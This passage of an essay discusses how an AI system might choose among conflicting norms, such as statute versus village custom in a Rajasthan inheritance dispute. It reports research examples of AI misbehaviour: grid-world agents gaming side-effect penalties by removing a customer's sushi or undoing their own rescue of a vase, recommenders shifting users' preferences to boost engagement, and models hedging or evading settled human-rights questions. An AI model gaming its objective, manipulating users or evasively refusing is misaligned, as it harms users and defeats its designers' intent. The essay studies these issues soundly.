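### Fixed and moving baselines

An agent told to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way if nobody has mentioned the vase. Rather than list everything an agent must not break, a designer can penalize it for changing the world more than the task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's total reward at each step as

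*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s*′ₜ₊₁).

Here *r* is the reward for doing the task, given the current state *s* and the agent's action *a*. The function *d* measures how far the next state is from a baseline state *s*′, and *β* sets how much that distance matters. Moral conservatism has a similar structure, where the baseline corresponds to the existing norms and *β* to how strong the reasons for departing from them have to be.

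One option is a fixed baseline, which is the state of the world when the agent started. This works if only the agent changes anything, but it can fail when other things change too. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish toward a hungry customer and the agent only has to cross the room. Once the customer eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so the agent has a reason to take the dish off the belt. Agents with a fixed baseline did this under both measures of distance from the baseline that were sensitive to how much had changed.

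The alternative is a moving baseline, the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. The customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent receives no penalty when the customer eats it. With this baseline, the agents did not interfere with the dish.

The comparison with norms is only an analogy, since customs differ from dishes and the experiments took place in small grid worlds, but it shows how a well-meant presumption could go wrong. Suppose 40% of people in a district support equal shares for daughters when a model finishes training, and support would reach 60% in five years without any AI. The table gives the penalty, in percentage points, for four possible outcomes.

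| Support after five years | The AI's effect | Penalty with the fixed baseline (40%) | Penalty with the moving baseline (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Stopped the change | 0 | 20 |
| 50% | Slowed the change | 10 | 10 |
| 60% | None overall | 20 | 0 |
| 75% | Sped the change up | 35 | 15 |

Under the fixed baseline, the best outcome is one where the system has talked people out of a change they would have made on their own. When families in Nagaur and Jodhpur named girls as heirs, the system would count that as damage to prevent. A developer could cause this unintentionally by training a system to protect the norms in its data and then leaving it running while people changed their minds. The moving baseline fits the better arguments for conservatism, on which norms deserve respect because people can adjust them.

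The moving baseline has its own fault, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In another test, a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for removing it. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so saving it counts as a lasting departure from the baseline. Some agents collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt. A system that had helped a women's group win over a village might likewise have a reason to steer the next family back toward *haq tyag*, to cancel its own effect.

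Krakovna and colleagues avoid this by resetting the baseline at every step. The agent compares the result of its latest action with what would have happened if it had skipped only that action, and it projects both forward to catch delayed effects. It is penalized once for each change and gains nothing by undoing it. For a chatbot, that would mean judging each answer against giving no answer, starting from the world as earlier answers had left it. This method can miss very small effects that add up. If each of a million conversations shifts a village's opinion by too little to measure, a developer will record no effect from any of them, even though the combined shift could be large.

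Doing nothing can also cause harm. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where an agent that stops steering will crash. Measured against that crash, spilling coffee in the car would not count as harm. If the sister in Rajasthan asks whether she has to sign and the model declines to answer, her relatives' account may be the only one she hears. With silence as the baseline, that outcome counts as normal, and giving her accurate information counts as interference.

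Their measure of distance is useful in her case too. It counts how many situations the agent has made harder to reach, so an action that closes off many options scores higher than one that is easy to reverse. If the agent waits for the sister's own answer, she can still sign next month. Once she has signed and registered a deed, she may spend years in court trying to get the land back, and she may fail. By this measure, drafting the deed is a larger intervention than delaying it, even if the deed is normal by local custom.

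### When AI has already shaped opinion

A moving baseline requires knowing what would have happened without the system. Krakovna and colleagues could calculate this because they had a perfect model of their grid worlds. The closest attempt for human opinion concerns recommender systems, which choose what people see in a feed. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues wanted to stop such systems from changing people's tastes just to make them easier to satisfy.

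The researchers called comparing people with their initial preferences a "very crude" test, because people change their minds all the time and a system that minimized this distance would try to keep them as they were. They preferred to ask how preferences would have shifted naturally. Ideally, they would have observed people who could see all the available content and choose freely among it. Since no such people exist, they used a recommender that picked items at random as a substitute.

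In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, a recommender trained only to maximize long-term engagement pushed users' preferences toward one spot. Penalizing it for departures from both baselines cut its engagement score from 7.5 to 5.3, but the content it chose suited users' initial and natural preferences far better. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that real people are more complicated than the simulated users.

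It is hard to think of an equivalent for norms. A chatbot that gave random answers would not show what people would believe without chatbots. A developer could compare users with people who do not use AI, but the two groups probably differ in age, income and schooling, and they talk to one another. Extending the trend from before AI would also be unreliable. Of the 40 countries that Daryani and colleagues studied, only ten had clearly moved in a steady direction. Six had reversed, four had barely moved, and the data showed no clear path for the other 20. A trial that gave some villages access to a system a year before others would be more convincing, but it would show only the effect of one year of access in one place.

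Models also affect the evidence that later models learn from. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) warned that training on the language of one moment can lock in temporary norms. It described a loop in which a model repeats a norm, people adopt the model's wording, and that wording becomes more common in the text used to train the next model. Retraining, the standard remedy for an outdated model, would then pass on some of the old model's influence as though it were fresh public opinion. New surveys would not fully solve the problem, because they would record what people think after years of talking to AI.

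The last surveys from before people widely used chatbots are therefore unusually valuable, since AI had little chance to influence the answers. The WVS finished most of its latest round by 2022. But a developer that treated those results as the true status quo would return to a fixed baseline, and its system would have a reason to resist every later change, including changes people made without help from AI.

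## Rules for choosing when the reference points conflict

Each of the five reference points leads to sensible answers to some requests and bad answers to others, so a developer using more than one needs a rule for deciding which applies. Judges and managers have needed such rules for much longer. A judge may have to decide which country's law covers a family with members in two countries, and a manager may have to decide whose ethics to follow at a factory abroad.

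### Conflict of laws

Conflict of laws is the set of rules a court uses to decide which country's law applies to a dispute with links abroad. The court first classifies the question, for instance as one about inheritance or marriage. Each class of question has a connecting factor, a fact such as a person's residence or the location of land, that determines which country's law applies. The court then applies that country's rule, even if the court's own law would give a different answer. It refuses only if the result would violate the basic principles of its legal system, which lawyers call public policy.

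How a court classifies a claim can by itself decide the case. A Maltese couple moved to Algeria, then under French rule, and the husband bought land there. When he died, his widow claimed a share of it under Maltese law. French law governed inheritance of the land because it was in Algeria, and would have given her nothing. Maltese law governed the property rights that came with her marriage because the couple had married and first lived in Malta. In 1889 a court in Algiers classified her claim as one about marital property, so she won.

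The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 650/2012 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012) sets out the remaining steps for inheritance in most EU countries. Suppose a Moroccan citizen dies after living for many years in Lyon, leaving a flat, a son and a daughter. The regulation generally applies the law of the country where he habitually lived when he died, so French law governs his whole estate and the children share equally. But it lets a person choose the law of his nationality in a will. If he chose Moroccan law, the son would generally receive twice as much as the daughter. A French court would have to apply that rule unless doing so was "manifestly incompatible" with French public policy.

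This method suits a developer that doesn't want to rank the world's norms, because a court can classify a question and apply a connecting factor without asking which country has the better law. But whoever writes the connecting factors still influences the results. For example, migrants come under the law of their new country if the factor is residence, but keep the law of their old one if it is nationality. The regulation also gives the choice to the father, although the daughter suffers the consequences.

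The public policy exception requires the court to judge the foreign rule. *Public policy*, a guide to the exception, argues that a court should be able to set aside a law under which daughters inherit half as much as their brothers. It leaves open how closely the case must be connected to the court's own country, such as whether the father must have been a citizen or resident or need only have owned a flat there. An AI system has a more basic problem. A French court applies the public policy of France, but a model used worldwide has no country whose basic principles it could apply, so its developer would have to write a substitute.

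Two of the regulation's more technical rules are also useful for an AI system. The first concerns countries like India, where different groups live under different inheritance laws. A court uses the country's own rules to decide which law covers the family. If the country has no such rules, the court applies the law with which the dead person had the closest connection. An agent that followed this rule would check which law covers the brother's family instead of assuming that the majority's law does.

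The second concerns cases where several laws might apply. An heir who waives an inheritance can use a form that satisfies either the law governing the estate or the law of the place where she lives. By contrast, an agreement about the future estates of several people is admissible only if every law that would govern those estates permits it. An act is easier to carry out when any one law is enough than when all of them must permit it. A developer could let an agent help plan a wedding ceremony if any relevant set of norms permits it, but help transfer a person's land only if all of them do. The stricter test should apply only to taking the land. If it also applied to keeping the land, the sister could refuse to sign only if the village's custom permitted it.

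### The margin of appreciation

The European Court of Human Rights applies one treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, to countries whose morals differ. It allows each state some latitude, called the margin of appreciation, in deciding how far to restrict a right. In morally conservative terms, the margin is how strongly the Court presumes in favour of a country's norms, and it varies with the question.

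In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), three women who had travelled from Ireland to England for abortions challenged Irish law at the European Court of Human Rights. The law allowed abortion only when the woman's life was at risk. A and B had sought abortions for reasons of health or well-being, and A was living in poverty. C feared that her pregnancy would bring back a rare cancer.

The Court accepted that the ban interfered with A's and B's private lives, so Ireland had to justify it. Ireland said the ban was meant to protect morals, which meant the judges had to establish what Irish morals were. Their main evidence was a 1983 referendum in which a large majority voted to protect the unborn in the constitution. A and B cited opinion polls to show that people had changed their minds, but the judges found the polls too limited to displace the government's account. They reasoned that national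 authorities usually know a country's morals better than an international judge does, because of their "direct and continuous contact with the vital forces of their countries".

The judges then decided how wide the margin should be. It is normally narrow when an important part of someone's existence or identity is at stake, and wider when a case raises sensitive moral questions on which European states disagree. They first gave Ireland a wide margin, then considered whether a European consensus narrowed it. A and B could have had abortions on request in about 30 of the 47 member states. A could have had one on health and well-being grounds in about 40, and B on well-being grounds in about 35. Only three states had stricter laws than Ireland.

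The Court agreed that this was a consensus but held that it did not decisively narrow the margin, because European states had not agreed on when life begins. The judges reasoned that if Ireland could answer that question for itself, it could also decide how to balance the interests of the fetus against those of the woman. They gave weight to women's ability to travel abroad lawfully for an abortion and to get information and medical care in Ireland. The Court ruled against A and B by eleven votes to six.

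The result depended on which question the judges chose when they looked for agreement. European states largely agreed about when to allow abortion, but not about the philosophical question behind it. Someone could shift the question in the same way in almost any dispute over norms. Most countries' laws give daughters equal shares of an inheritance, but a government that opposes this could reply that the world has no consensus on what sons and daughters owe their parents. A developer that relies on consensus therefore has to say in advance which question people must agree on.

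The six dissenting judges, whose opinion Lexploria reproduces, saw a strong consensus and thought this would be one of the rare cases in which the Court did not let a consensus narrow the margin. Strasbourg Observers (2011), a blog about the Court, also treats the case as an exception, and adds that the Court is unlikely to accept moral views that in essence express prejudice against a disfavoured group. This gives developers a reason to examine a norm's justification as well as its popularity.

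The evidence about Irish morals was also old. Nobody under 45 in 2010 had been old enough to vote in the 1983 referendum. In 2018, about two thirds of voters voted to remove the constitutional clause that about two thirds had approved in 1983. Opinion may have moved a great deal after 2010, so the later vote does not prove that the polls were right. But the judges had put the burden of proof on those who said morals had changed, and a model that relies on an old survey would do the same.

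C won because Irish law entitled a woman to an abortion if her life was at risk, but neither doctors nor courts offered her an effective way to establish that she qualified. Ireland had failed to make its own rule usable, so the judges did not have to choose between Irish and European morals on this point. The same reasoning applies to the sister in Rajasthan, who has a share under Indian law but may have no practical way to claim it. An agent that explains how to claim it would uphold an existing norm of her own country.

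The European Court of Human Rights has also limited how far a state may defer to communities within it. A member of Greece's Muslim minority left his whole estate to his wife, Chatitze Molla Sali, in a will made under ordinary Greek law. Greek courts applied Islamic inheritance law instead, and she lost three quarters of it. In 2018 the Court ruled in her favour, holding that a state cannot deny members of a minority the right to use the ordinary law. A developer could apply the same principle by treating a community's rules as binding only on members who accept them.

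### Integrative social contracts theory

Managers who work across cultures usually have no court to tell them whose norms apply. In *Precis for Ties that Bind*, Donaldson and Dunfee (2000) summarize integrative social contracts theory, their method for such cases. They hold that unspoken understandings bind industries and companies into moral communities, and that a deeper, universal contract overrides those understandings.

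A manager who follows the theory first identifies the communities involved and their norms. Every community has "moral free space", or room to set its own rules. A rule counts as an authentic norm if most members follow it and members can both object to it and leave the community. The manager then checks each authentic norm against the hypernorms, which are principles so fundamental that people can use them to judge all other norms, and rejects any norm that violates a hypernorm. If the remaining norms of two communities conflict, the manager uses priority rules to choose between them.

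*Haq tyag* might fail the authenticity test before the manager checks it against the hypernorms. A sister who risks ostracism for refusing has little freedom to object or leave, so the custom may not be authentic. The same custom could pass in a village where women can refuse without losing their families. The theory therefore requires a manager to know how a community treats dissenters, which an agent is unlikely to learn from the brother.

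Hypernorms are harder to identify. Scherer's *Can Hypernorms Be Justified?* (2015) describes three kinds. Procedural hypernorms protect the rights to object and to leave. Structural ones support basic institutions, such as property and fair treatment under the law. Substantive ones concern what is right and good. Donaldson and Dunfee list eleven types of evidence that a principle is a hypernorm, including the laws of many countries, the precepts of major religions, global industry standards and the support of international organizations. They also list three types of evidence against it, including that applying the principle would violate a widely recognized human right.

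The reference points conflict over equal inheritance, which the laws of most countries support and traditional Islamic law opposes. The list has no rule a manager could use to weigh one against the other. The structural right to property doesn't settle it either, because the brother and sister disagree about who should own the land.

Scherer objects that the list is ad hoc and that powerful groups shape much of the evidence on it. Industry standards, for example, may reflect what large companies found convenient. Donaldson and Dunfee thought applying hypernorms was "relatively easy and noncontroversial", but Dunfee later conceded that some people had real difficulty identifying them. One of their examples is a Korean chemical plant where workers refused to wear helmets because of local custom. Scherer found it unclear when international safety standards should override such a custom.

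*Social Contract Theory and Gender Discrimination*, an early critique, found that Donaldson and Dunfee's writings up to that point contained no hypernorm condemning even the most blatant sex discrimination in a country whose norms tolerated it. If so, a manager could follow the theory carefully and still discriminate. A developer that wants a floor to protect daughters has to write that protection down, because a general appeal to universal norms may not include it.

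Donaldson and Dunfee's 1999 book, *Ties That Bind*, gives six priority rules for the conflicts that remain. The table applies each rule to the Rajasthan settlement, assuming that both the statute and the custom have passed the earlier tests.

| Priority rule | What it suggests for the settlement |
|---|---|
| Use a community's own norms for dealings within it that do not significantly harm others | The custom, if the sister's loss does not count as harm |
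| Use a community's own rule for settling conflicts between norms, on the same condition | The statute, since the Hindu Succession Act overrides custom on matters it covers |
| Prefer the norms of the larger community | The statute, because India is larger than the village |
| Prefer norms that the economic environment depends on | Unclear, since buyers and lenders need clear title under either rule |
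| Prefer the norm that is consistent with more of the others | The statute, if other countries' laws count |
| Prefer precise norms to vague ones | Little help, because both are precise |

The rules mostly favour the statute, but a manager who applied only the first could choose the custom. Donaldson and Dunfee present them as rules of thumb. The preference for larger communities is also hard to reconcile with the argument from long use, which often favours the small community that has lived with a norm. Without limits, that preference would let global opinion override any country's norms.

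Companies seem to have adopted few rules for choosing between conflicting norms. Halff (2010), in *Codes of conduct*, examined the codes of two sets of large international corporations. Most of the codes either did not acknowledge that equally binding norms can conflict or gave employees no priority rules for such cases, so a developer would find few ready-made corporate models.

### A procedure for an AI system

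The following procedure is an illustration that combines parts of all three methods, not a tested design.

1. List everyone whose property, duties or safety the request would affect, including people outside the conversation.
2. Check whether the reference points agree about what to do. If they do, follow them, subject to the floor.
3. If they disagree, choose a reference point by subject matter.
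4. Apply a floor, a small set of standards that no local norm may override.
5. Ask the user for any missing fact that would change the answer.
6. Disclose which norm the answer relies on and what the system assumed.

Choosing by subject matter works like classification in conflict of laws. The developer decides in advance which reference point applies to each kind of question, so the system does not have to decide in each conversation whose morals are best.

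| Subject | Reference point to start from | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Property, marriage status, permits | National law, including any personal law that covers the family | Strangers rely on it, and people can challenge it in court |
| Manners, hospitality, ceremonies | Local custom | Mistakes do little harm, and local people know best |
| Worship, professional conduct | The user's community, for willing members | Members have accepted its rules |
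| Harm that crosses a border | The laws of both places, with help only if both permit the act | Neither side should set the terms alone |

The system uses global opinion as evidence when it considers whether the reasons against a local norm are strong enough, but does not put global opinion first for any subject. When it can identify nothing better, it falls back on the norms in the model's training data and should tell the user that it is doing so. The scheme does not cover questions of fact, because no reference point can make a false statement true.

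The reference point determines which norm gets the presumption, but not how strong that presumption is. To set its strength, the developer could borrow from the margin of appreciation, so that the system defers readily on seating plans and much less readily on anything that affects a person's body, liberty or livelihood.

Suppose the floor in the inheritance case has three rules: the system does not help threaten anyone, does not help dispose of an adult's property without that adult's consent, and does not mislead people about their legal rights. Public policy and hypernorms have the same function as this floor. Whether any such floor is itself partisan is a separate question. This one deliberately omits equal inheritance, which makes it easier for people with different traditions to accept but gives daughters less protection.

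### The brother's request

The brother asks for a deed in which his sister gives up her share of the family's farmland. The people affected include both of them, any other siblings, and the sister's children, who might otherwise inherit her share.

Both reference points, the statute and the custom, allow a sister to give her share away, but they disagree about what to assume before she has spoken. The custom presumes that she will sign, while the statute leaves the share with her until she validly gives it up. The system should treat this as a conflict because the brother has asked for help with that step.

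The question is about title to land, so the system starts from national law. Courts generally apply the law of the place where the land lies, which here is India, even if the sister lives in London. The system then has to find out which inheritance law covers the family, because the sister's starting share may depend on whether she is Hindu, Muslim or Santhal.

The floor prevents the system from preparing the waiver until the sister has consented. The system should ask the brother which inheritance law covers the family, whether the family had already completed a valid division, and how his sister can give her own answer. Meanwhile, it could draft a division that gives every heir their legal share, or a neutral letter telling the sister what she owns and inviting her to decide. It should tell the brother that it has started from Indian law and that it can help with a deed if she wants to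 give him the land.

A weakness of this procedure is that the brother could paste in a message and claim that his sister wrote it. A chatbot may have no way to check, so an agent that can file documents needs stronger proof, such as a meeting between the sister and an independent lawyer. This is worth the delay to the brother because a mistake could deprive his sister of her land.

### The sister's request

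Now suppose the sister asks the same system whether she has to sign. The people affected and the conflict between the statute and the custom are the same. The subject is still title to land, so the system again starts from Indian law. It can tell her that the law doesn't require her to give up whatever share she has.

The floor matters less for her question about the law, but it still rules out misleading her about her rights or helping relatives threaten her. The system should ask whether she has already signed anything, because a registered deed would change her options, and whether refusing would put her in danger or leave her without a home. It should share any reliable information about other women in the district or, if it has none, say that it can't tell how many of them sign.

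The system should then help with whichever choice she makes. She might want a polite refusal, or a letter that offers her brother the use of the land for five years while she keeps her title. She might also want to give him the land outright, perhaps because he supported her through university. If she is willing and informed, the system should help her do that, even if the developer dislikes the custom. It should give both siblings the same account of the law and the custom.

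A different rule at any step could change what one or both of them receive.

| Step | Different rule | Result for the brother | Result for the sister |
|---|---|---|---|
| List those affected | Count only the user | He may get the waiver at once | She still learns her rights |
| Check agreement | Treat the norms as agreeing if all permit a waiver | He gets the waiver if the floor does not stop it | The answer may pass over the dispute about what people expect of her |
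| Choose by subject | Use village custom for family land | The system presumes that she should sign | She has to justify refusing |
| Choose by subject | Use the law of the affected person's home, here England | He may have a stronger claim if their father left him the land in a will | She loses the share from birth that the Indian Act gives a Hindu daughter |
| Apply a floor | Require equal shares for daughters | The system refuses to draft an unequal division, even for a Muslim family following its own law | A willing sister may be unable to get help giving her share away |
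| Ask for facts | Assume that the majority's law applies | A Muslim or Santhal family may get the wrong draft | She may hear the wrong share |
| Disclose the basis | Give only the conclusion | He cannot correct a mistaken assumption | She cannot tell law from custom |

The outcome depends mostly on two rules, the choice by subject matter and the floor, and the sister is safest when both apply. If the developer assigned family land to custom, the consent rule in the floor would still protect her, but the system would treat her refusal as needing an explanation. If the developer instead kept national law and removed the consent rule, a system that trusted the brother's word about her wishes might still draft the waiver.

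### Predictability, information and power

The methods differ in how easily people can foresee the result, in how much the decision-maker has to know, and in who gains influence.

| Method | Predictability | Information needed | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict of laws | High, except on classification and public policy | Where people live, where property lies, and what the foreign law requires | Legislators who write the connecting factors, and people who can move or choose a law |
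| Margin of appreciation | Low in new moral disputes | Laws across many countries, evidence of national morals, and the effect on the person | National governments, and the judges who decide what counts as consensus |
| Integrative social contracts theory | Low when hypernorms are disputed | Who follows a norm, who can object or leave, and what supports a hypernorm | Managers, and often larger communities |
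| The illustrative procedure | Fairly high for property, lower where subjects overlap | All of the above in some cases, plus the answer of an absent person | The developer that writes the subject list and the floor |

Conflict of laws lets a family know in advance which country's law applies, but a rule that ignores results can subject a daughter to a law that gives her half a son's share. The margin of appreciation lets judges consider her circumstances, but makes the outcome hard to predict. An AI system that answers millions of people has more reason than a single court to favour predictable rules, because users can't appeal each answer and small inconsistencies are hard to detect. It can reserve case-by-case judgment for high-stakes cases.

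The information each method needs also affects whom it serves well. A connecting factor such as the location of land is easier to check than whether women in a village can object to a custom. A developer could reduce the research by asking only for facts that might change the result. For example, an AI can help a user write a wedding toast without knowing how the user's village treats dissent.

Judges make the final decision under conflict of laws and the margin of appreciation. They publish their reasons, and later courts can correct them. The developer of an AI system would write the rules, apply them through the model and judge its own performance, and no court would review its decisions. Scherer turns to discourse ethics, which tests norms through argument under fair procedures instead of relying on a contract that people have only hypothetically accepted. A developer could apply this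 by publishing the subject list and floor and letting people who live under different norms challenge them. That would reduce its power somewhat, but the developer would still choose whom to hear and what to change.

### Which parts exist in AI systems

Developers and researchers have built parts of this procedure. The root rules in OpenAI's Model Spec work like a floor, and the company's localization policy covers part of the disclosure step. Zhang and colleagues built a norm generator that could help supply local norms. Arif and colleagues found that false norms easily misled the models they tested. This matters in the brother's case because the procedure depends on the AI not accepting his account of the custom as settled.

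Methods for choosing which country's law applies are less developed. Kolt and colleagues propose putting rules about jurisdiction into a model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation, and into the software around it. They call for evaluations of how accurately AI systems determine the applicable jurisdiction. They also describe research that collects earlier decisions to guide later ones. Such a collection might help a system classify requests consistently, for example by treating a "family settlement" as a transfer of land even when the user describes it as a ceremony.

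The procedure is still an untested sketch. Good results on each step separately would not show that the steps work together, because an early mistake can spoil everything after it. If the first step leaves out the sister, the later steps will not cover her consent, however accurate the model is on Indian law.

Researchers could test a system by giving it the same dispute twice, once from the brother and once from the sister, with identical facts about the land. They could check whether the system described the law and the custom the same way to both users, and whether it waited for the sister's answer before drafting the waiver. They could then change one fact at a time, such as the family's religion or the sister's country of residence, and see whether the advice changed only where the rules required it. Lawyers and women from the district should help judge the results, because an AI judge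 might make the same mistakes as the system being tested.

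## Whether the choice can be morally neutral

A developer that published its subject list and its floor might still claim to take no side in moral disputes. It could argue that the morals come from the statute, the village or the congregation, and that it only decides where the system looks them up. If that were true, the developer would not have to defend its choice on moral grounds to the people who lose out because of it.

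### The regress argument

The case against neutrality has six steps:

1. In some cases, the reference points give different verdicts.
2. A developer that chooses one reference point settles those cases.
3. It makes the choice either for a moral reason or for some other reason.
4. If the reason is moral, the choice is a moral stance.
5. If the reason is not moral, something morally irrelevant decides who gets what.
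6. Any higher-level rule for choosing a reference point has rivals that would choose differently, so the same argument applies to that rule.

If the steps hold, no way of choosing is neutral among the moral views that disagree about those cases, which are the ones for which a developer needed a reference point. The developer can still avoid taking sides on many other tasks, such as fixing a spreadsheet, because they rarely involve a conflict between a statute and a custom.

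Suppose a developer picks national law because it can cheaply license a database of statutes and nobody sells one of village customs. Whether a sister in Rajasthan keeps her land then depends partly on which data was cheap to license. The developer may not have intended this, but if it learns of the effect and keeps the default, it has judged the effect acceptable. Tossing a coin would give both siblings an equal chance, but that is fair only if their claims are equally strong, and a sister with a legal right to her share would deny that they are.

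A vote among the five reference points would still require somebody to decide which of them to count, and in the Rajasthan case that decision settles the outcome. National law, global opinion and probably training data favour equal shares, while local custom and the brother's community favour the waiver, so equal shares win by three to two. If the developer excludes global opinion and training data because no society lives by either, the waiver wins by two to one.

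In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) finds the same pattern in technical methods that seem to avoid moral choices. An AI system could imitate a moral expert or infer values from the behaviour of large numbers of people, but someone must still choose the expert or decide whether the data should include people who behave badly. He writes that the question of what to align AI with "simply returns in different guises".

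### Sunstein on baselines

A well-known argument in American constitutional law is about mistaking a moral choice for a neutral starting point. New York's Bakeshop Act of 1895 barred bakery employees from working more than 10 hours a day or 60 hours a week. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down the limit five to four, holding that it violated liberty of contract, as Reason's *Lochner and Liberty* recounts. Many critics of the decision have accused the judges of activism.

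The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a different explanation in his 1987 article "Lochner's Legacy", arguing that the judges had treated the market order created by the common law as part of nature. The common law is the body of rules on property, contract and other matters that judges have built up case by case. With that market order as their baseline, the judges saw a limit on hours as interference and the enforcement of a baker's contract as leaving people alone. But the state had made the rules of property and contract too, and those rules helped determine how long a day a baker had to accept. The Court was therefore choosing between two sets of legal rules, although it saw only the limit on hours as a choice.

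In his 1993 book *The Partial Constitution*, Sunstein called this mistake "status quo neutrality". Bennett's review of the book, *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes*, quotes Sunstein's description of the mistake, in which a departure from existing arrangements looks partisan, while "respect for the status quo signals neutrality". Sunstein thinks a government needs public-regarding reasons for everything it does, including leaving things as they are.

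The developer of a morally conservative AI would make this mistake if it counted helping the sister refuse as activism and helping the brother get her signature as ordinary service. Law, custom and the family's own decisions produced the current division of the land, and each could have been different. Moral conservatism can avoid this mistake. Burke presumed that old institutions did good, and he gave reasons for this rather than calling them neutral. Sunstein accepts a status quo supported by good enough reasons, so the arguments from long use and shared expectations are the kind of defence he asks for.

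Historians dispute Sunstein's account of the Court. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, argues that the judges did not regard the common law as natural and were not trying to preserve the existing distribution of wealth. He also denies that the Court later abandoned *Lochner* because it had recognized a mistake about baselines. Sunstein conceded in *Reply Lochnering* (2003) that his article was not legal history, but he still saw a close connection between common-law baselines and the Court's narrow view of what states could regulate. Whichever account is right, a developer who treats existing entitlements as the starting point is making a choice.

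Bennett's criticism matters more here. He complains that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a good enough reason, and that Sunstein relies on the status quo himself. Sunstein recommends extensive regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers, roughly as American law already did. He also defends private property because it protects expectations and encourages people to plan. Bennett doubts that anyone could keep those benefits while reconsidering every entitlement whenever somebody proposed a new rule. If he is right, people have to hold most norms fixed while they examine a few. An AI system would need some baseline too, and its developer would have to defend the one it chose.

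### Neutral effects and neutral reasons

A rule is neutral in effect if it leaves every moral view equally well off. No developer can achieve this when the reference points conflict, because either the brother or the sister will end up with the disputed land. In larger disputes, nobody can even check. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) points out that an action's consequences are too uncertain for anyone to confirm that they were neutral. Neutral intentions don't help much either, because outsiders can't observe them and they don't change who gets the land.

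Neutrality of justification is more promising. It requires the reasons for a rule not to depend on the view that one way of life is better than another. "Daughters should be independent of their families" fails this test. "Buyers, lenders and heirs all need to know who owns the land" passes, and a brother who believes that land belongs to the male line could accept it even though he dislikes the result. Fisher and colleagues allow that this kind of neutrality may be possible for someone who accepts that it rests on particular values, such as tolerance.

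A developer could therefore give neutral reasons for its defaults, but such reasons can conflict. The need for clear title supports following the statute. Avoiding family feuds, which people with very different ideas of a good life also want, might support following the custom. To rank the two, the developer has to decide how much avoiding a feud matters compared with clear title to a farm, and it can't work that out from either reason.

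Consistency is a more modest aim than moral neutrality. In *Pornography and the First Amendment* (1986), Sunstein distinguishes weak and strong versions of the idea that judges should decide by neutral principles. Under the weak version, a judge should make each decision fit with the others she has made or might make. Under the strong version, she should not care who loses. Herbert Wechsler, the lawyer who made the idea famous, held the strong version, and it led him to doubt the Supreme Court's ruling against racially segregated schools. A system that followed the strong version would treat losing a farm and losing an expected gift as the same kind of loss. The weak version is achievable, and a developer can test for it by comparing the system's answers to the two siblings.

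### Why refusing to answer is not neutral

Fisher and colleagues argue that taking no position favours the stronger side, which would mean that a developer can't stay out of the dispute by having the system decline every question about it. They also warn that refusals could keep members of a minority from learning their rights. Identical refusals can also have very different effects, because the brother can take his request to a deed-writer while the sister may hear only her relatives' account.

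Inaction doesn't always favour the stronger side, though. If the system refuses to draft the deed, the sister keeps her share, because the law leaves it with her until she gives it up. But her relatives benefit if the system refuses to explain the law to her. Existing law and custom determine who gains when the system does nothing.

The developer would also need a list of disputed subjects, and people disagree about what belongs on it. Fisher and colleagues asked several models for their opinion of 48 statements that they thought needed no balancing, all based on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Claude 3.5 Sonnet nevertheless presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in 16.7%, while GPT-4o answered without hedging in 64.6%. An AI sorted the answers, and human checkers agreed with it only about 75% of the time. Developers have since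 replaced both models. Neither style of answer is neutral, because a direct answer endorses the right and a balanced one presents it as open to debate.

### Principles that different traditions can accept

Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, asks what principles for AI people could fairly agree on despite disagreeing about morality. He does not think developers should look for the true moral theory and build it into AI. Even if they found it, he argues, evidence and reason alone would probably not persuade everyone, so the developers would be imposing their values on people who reject them.

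One of his answers is an overlapping consensus, the political philosopher John Rawls's term for agreement on a principle among people who endorse it for different reasons. Some people support human rights because they believe that life is sacred, and others because rights have proved a good way to prevent suffering. Gabriel cites justifications for human rights from African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. He also notes that rights against violence have wide support but leave most questions open, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but have less support. An AI system that relied only on rights against violence would refuse to help threaten the sister, but would have no guidance on how to divide the land.

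People can also agree on a word but disagree about its meaning. Gabriel discusses a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including fairness and transparency. The documents differed over what the principles meant and how to apply them. More of them came from companies than from any other source, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that talk of a consensus may be premature.

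He also considers Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or place in society. Someone who might turn out to be either sibling would probably want the system to wait for the sister's consent, since a delay would harm the brother far less than a mistake would harm her.

Both methods start from the belief that people are free and equal. A family that thinks a father or brother speaks for its women does not share that belief, so the regress argument applies to the belief as well. This is a problem only for someone who wants the choice to be neutral. Gabriel is looking for fair principles, and a principle that several traditions accept for their own reasons has a better claim to be fair than one that only the developer accepts.

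### Standards that the affected people negotiate

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, want developers to align each AI system with standards suited to its social role, instead of with the preferences of a user, a company or humanity as a whole. Everyone with a stake would negotiate and agree on these standards. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives one reason for the change, which is that people who rate a model's answers are mostly judging whether an answer is good of its kind, such as a good summary, and not reporting what they want from life. Training also fixes those judgements as they were when the developer collected them, so negotiated standards would need regular revision too.

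Roles make some disagreements easier to settle. People who can't agree on what daughters deserve might still agree that whoever drafts a deed should check that everyone signing it understands it. Many notaries already have to do this.

However, the result of a negotiation depends on what happens if it fails. Suppose two siblings are dividing land worth 100, and a court fight would cost them 20 in total. They settle, and each gets what they would have received without a deal, plus half of the 20 they save.

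| If talks fail | Brother without a deal | Sister without a deal | Settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
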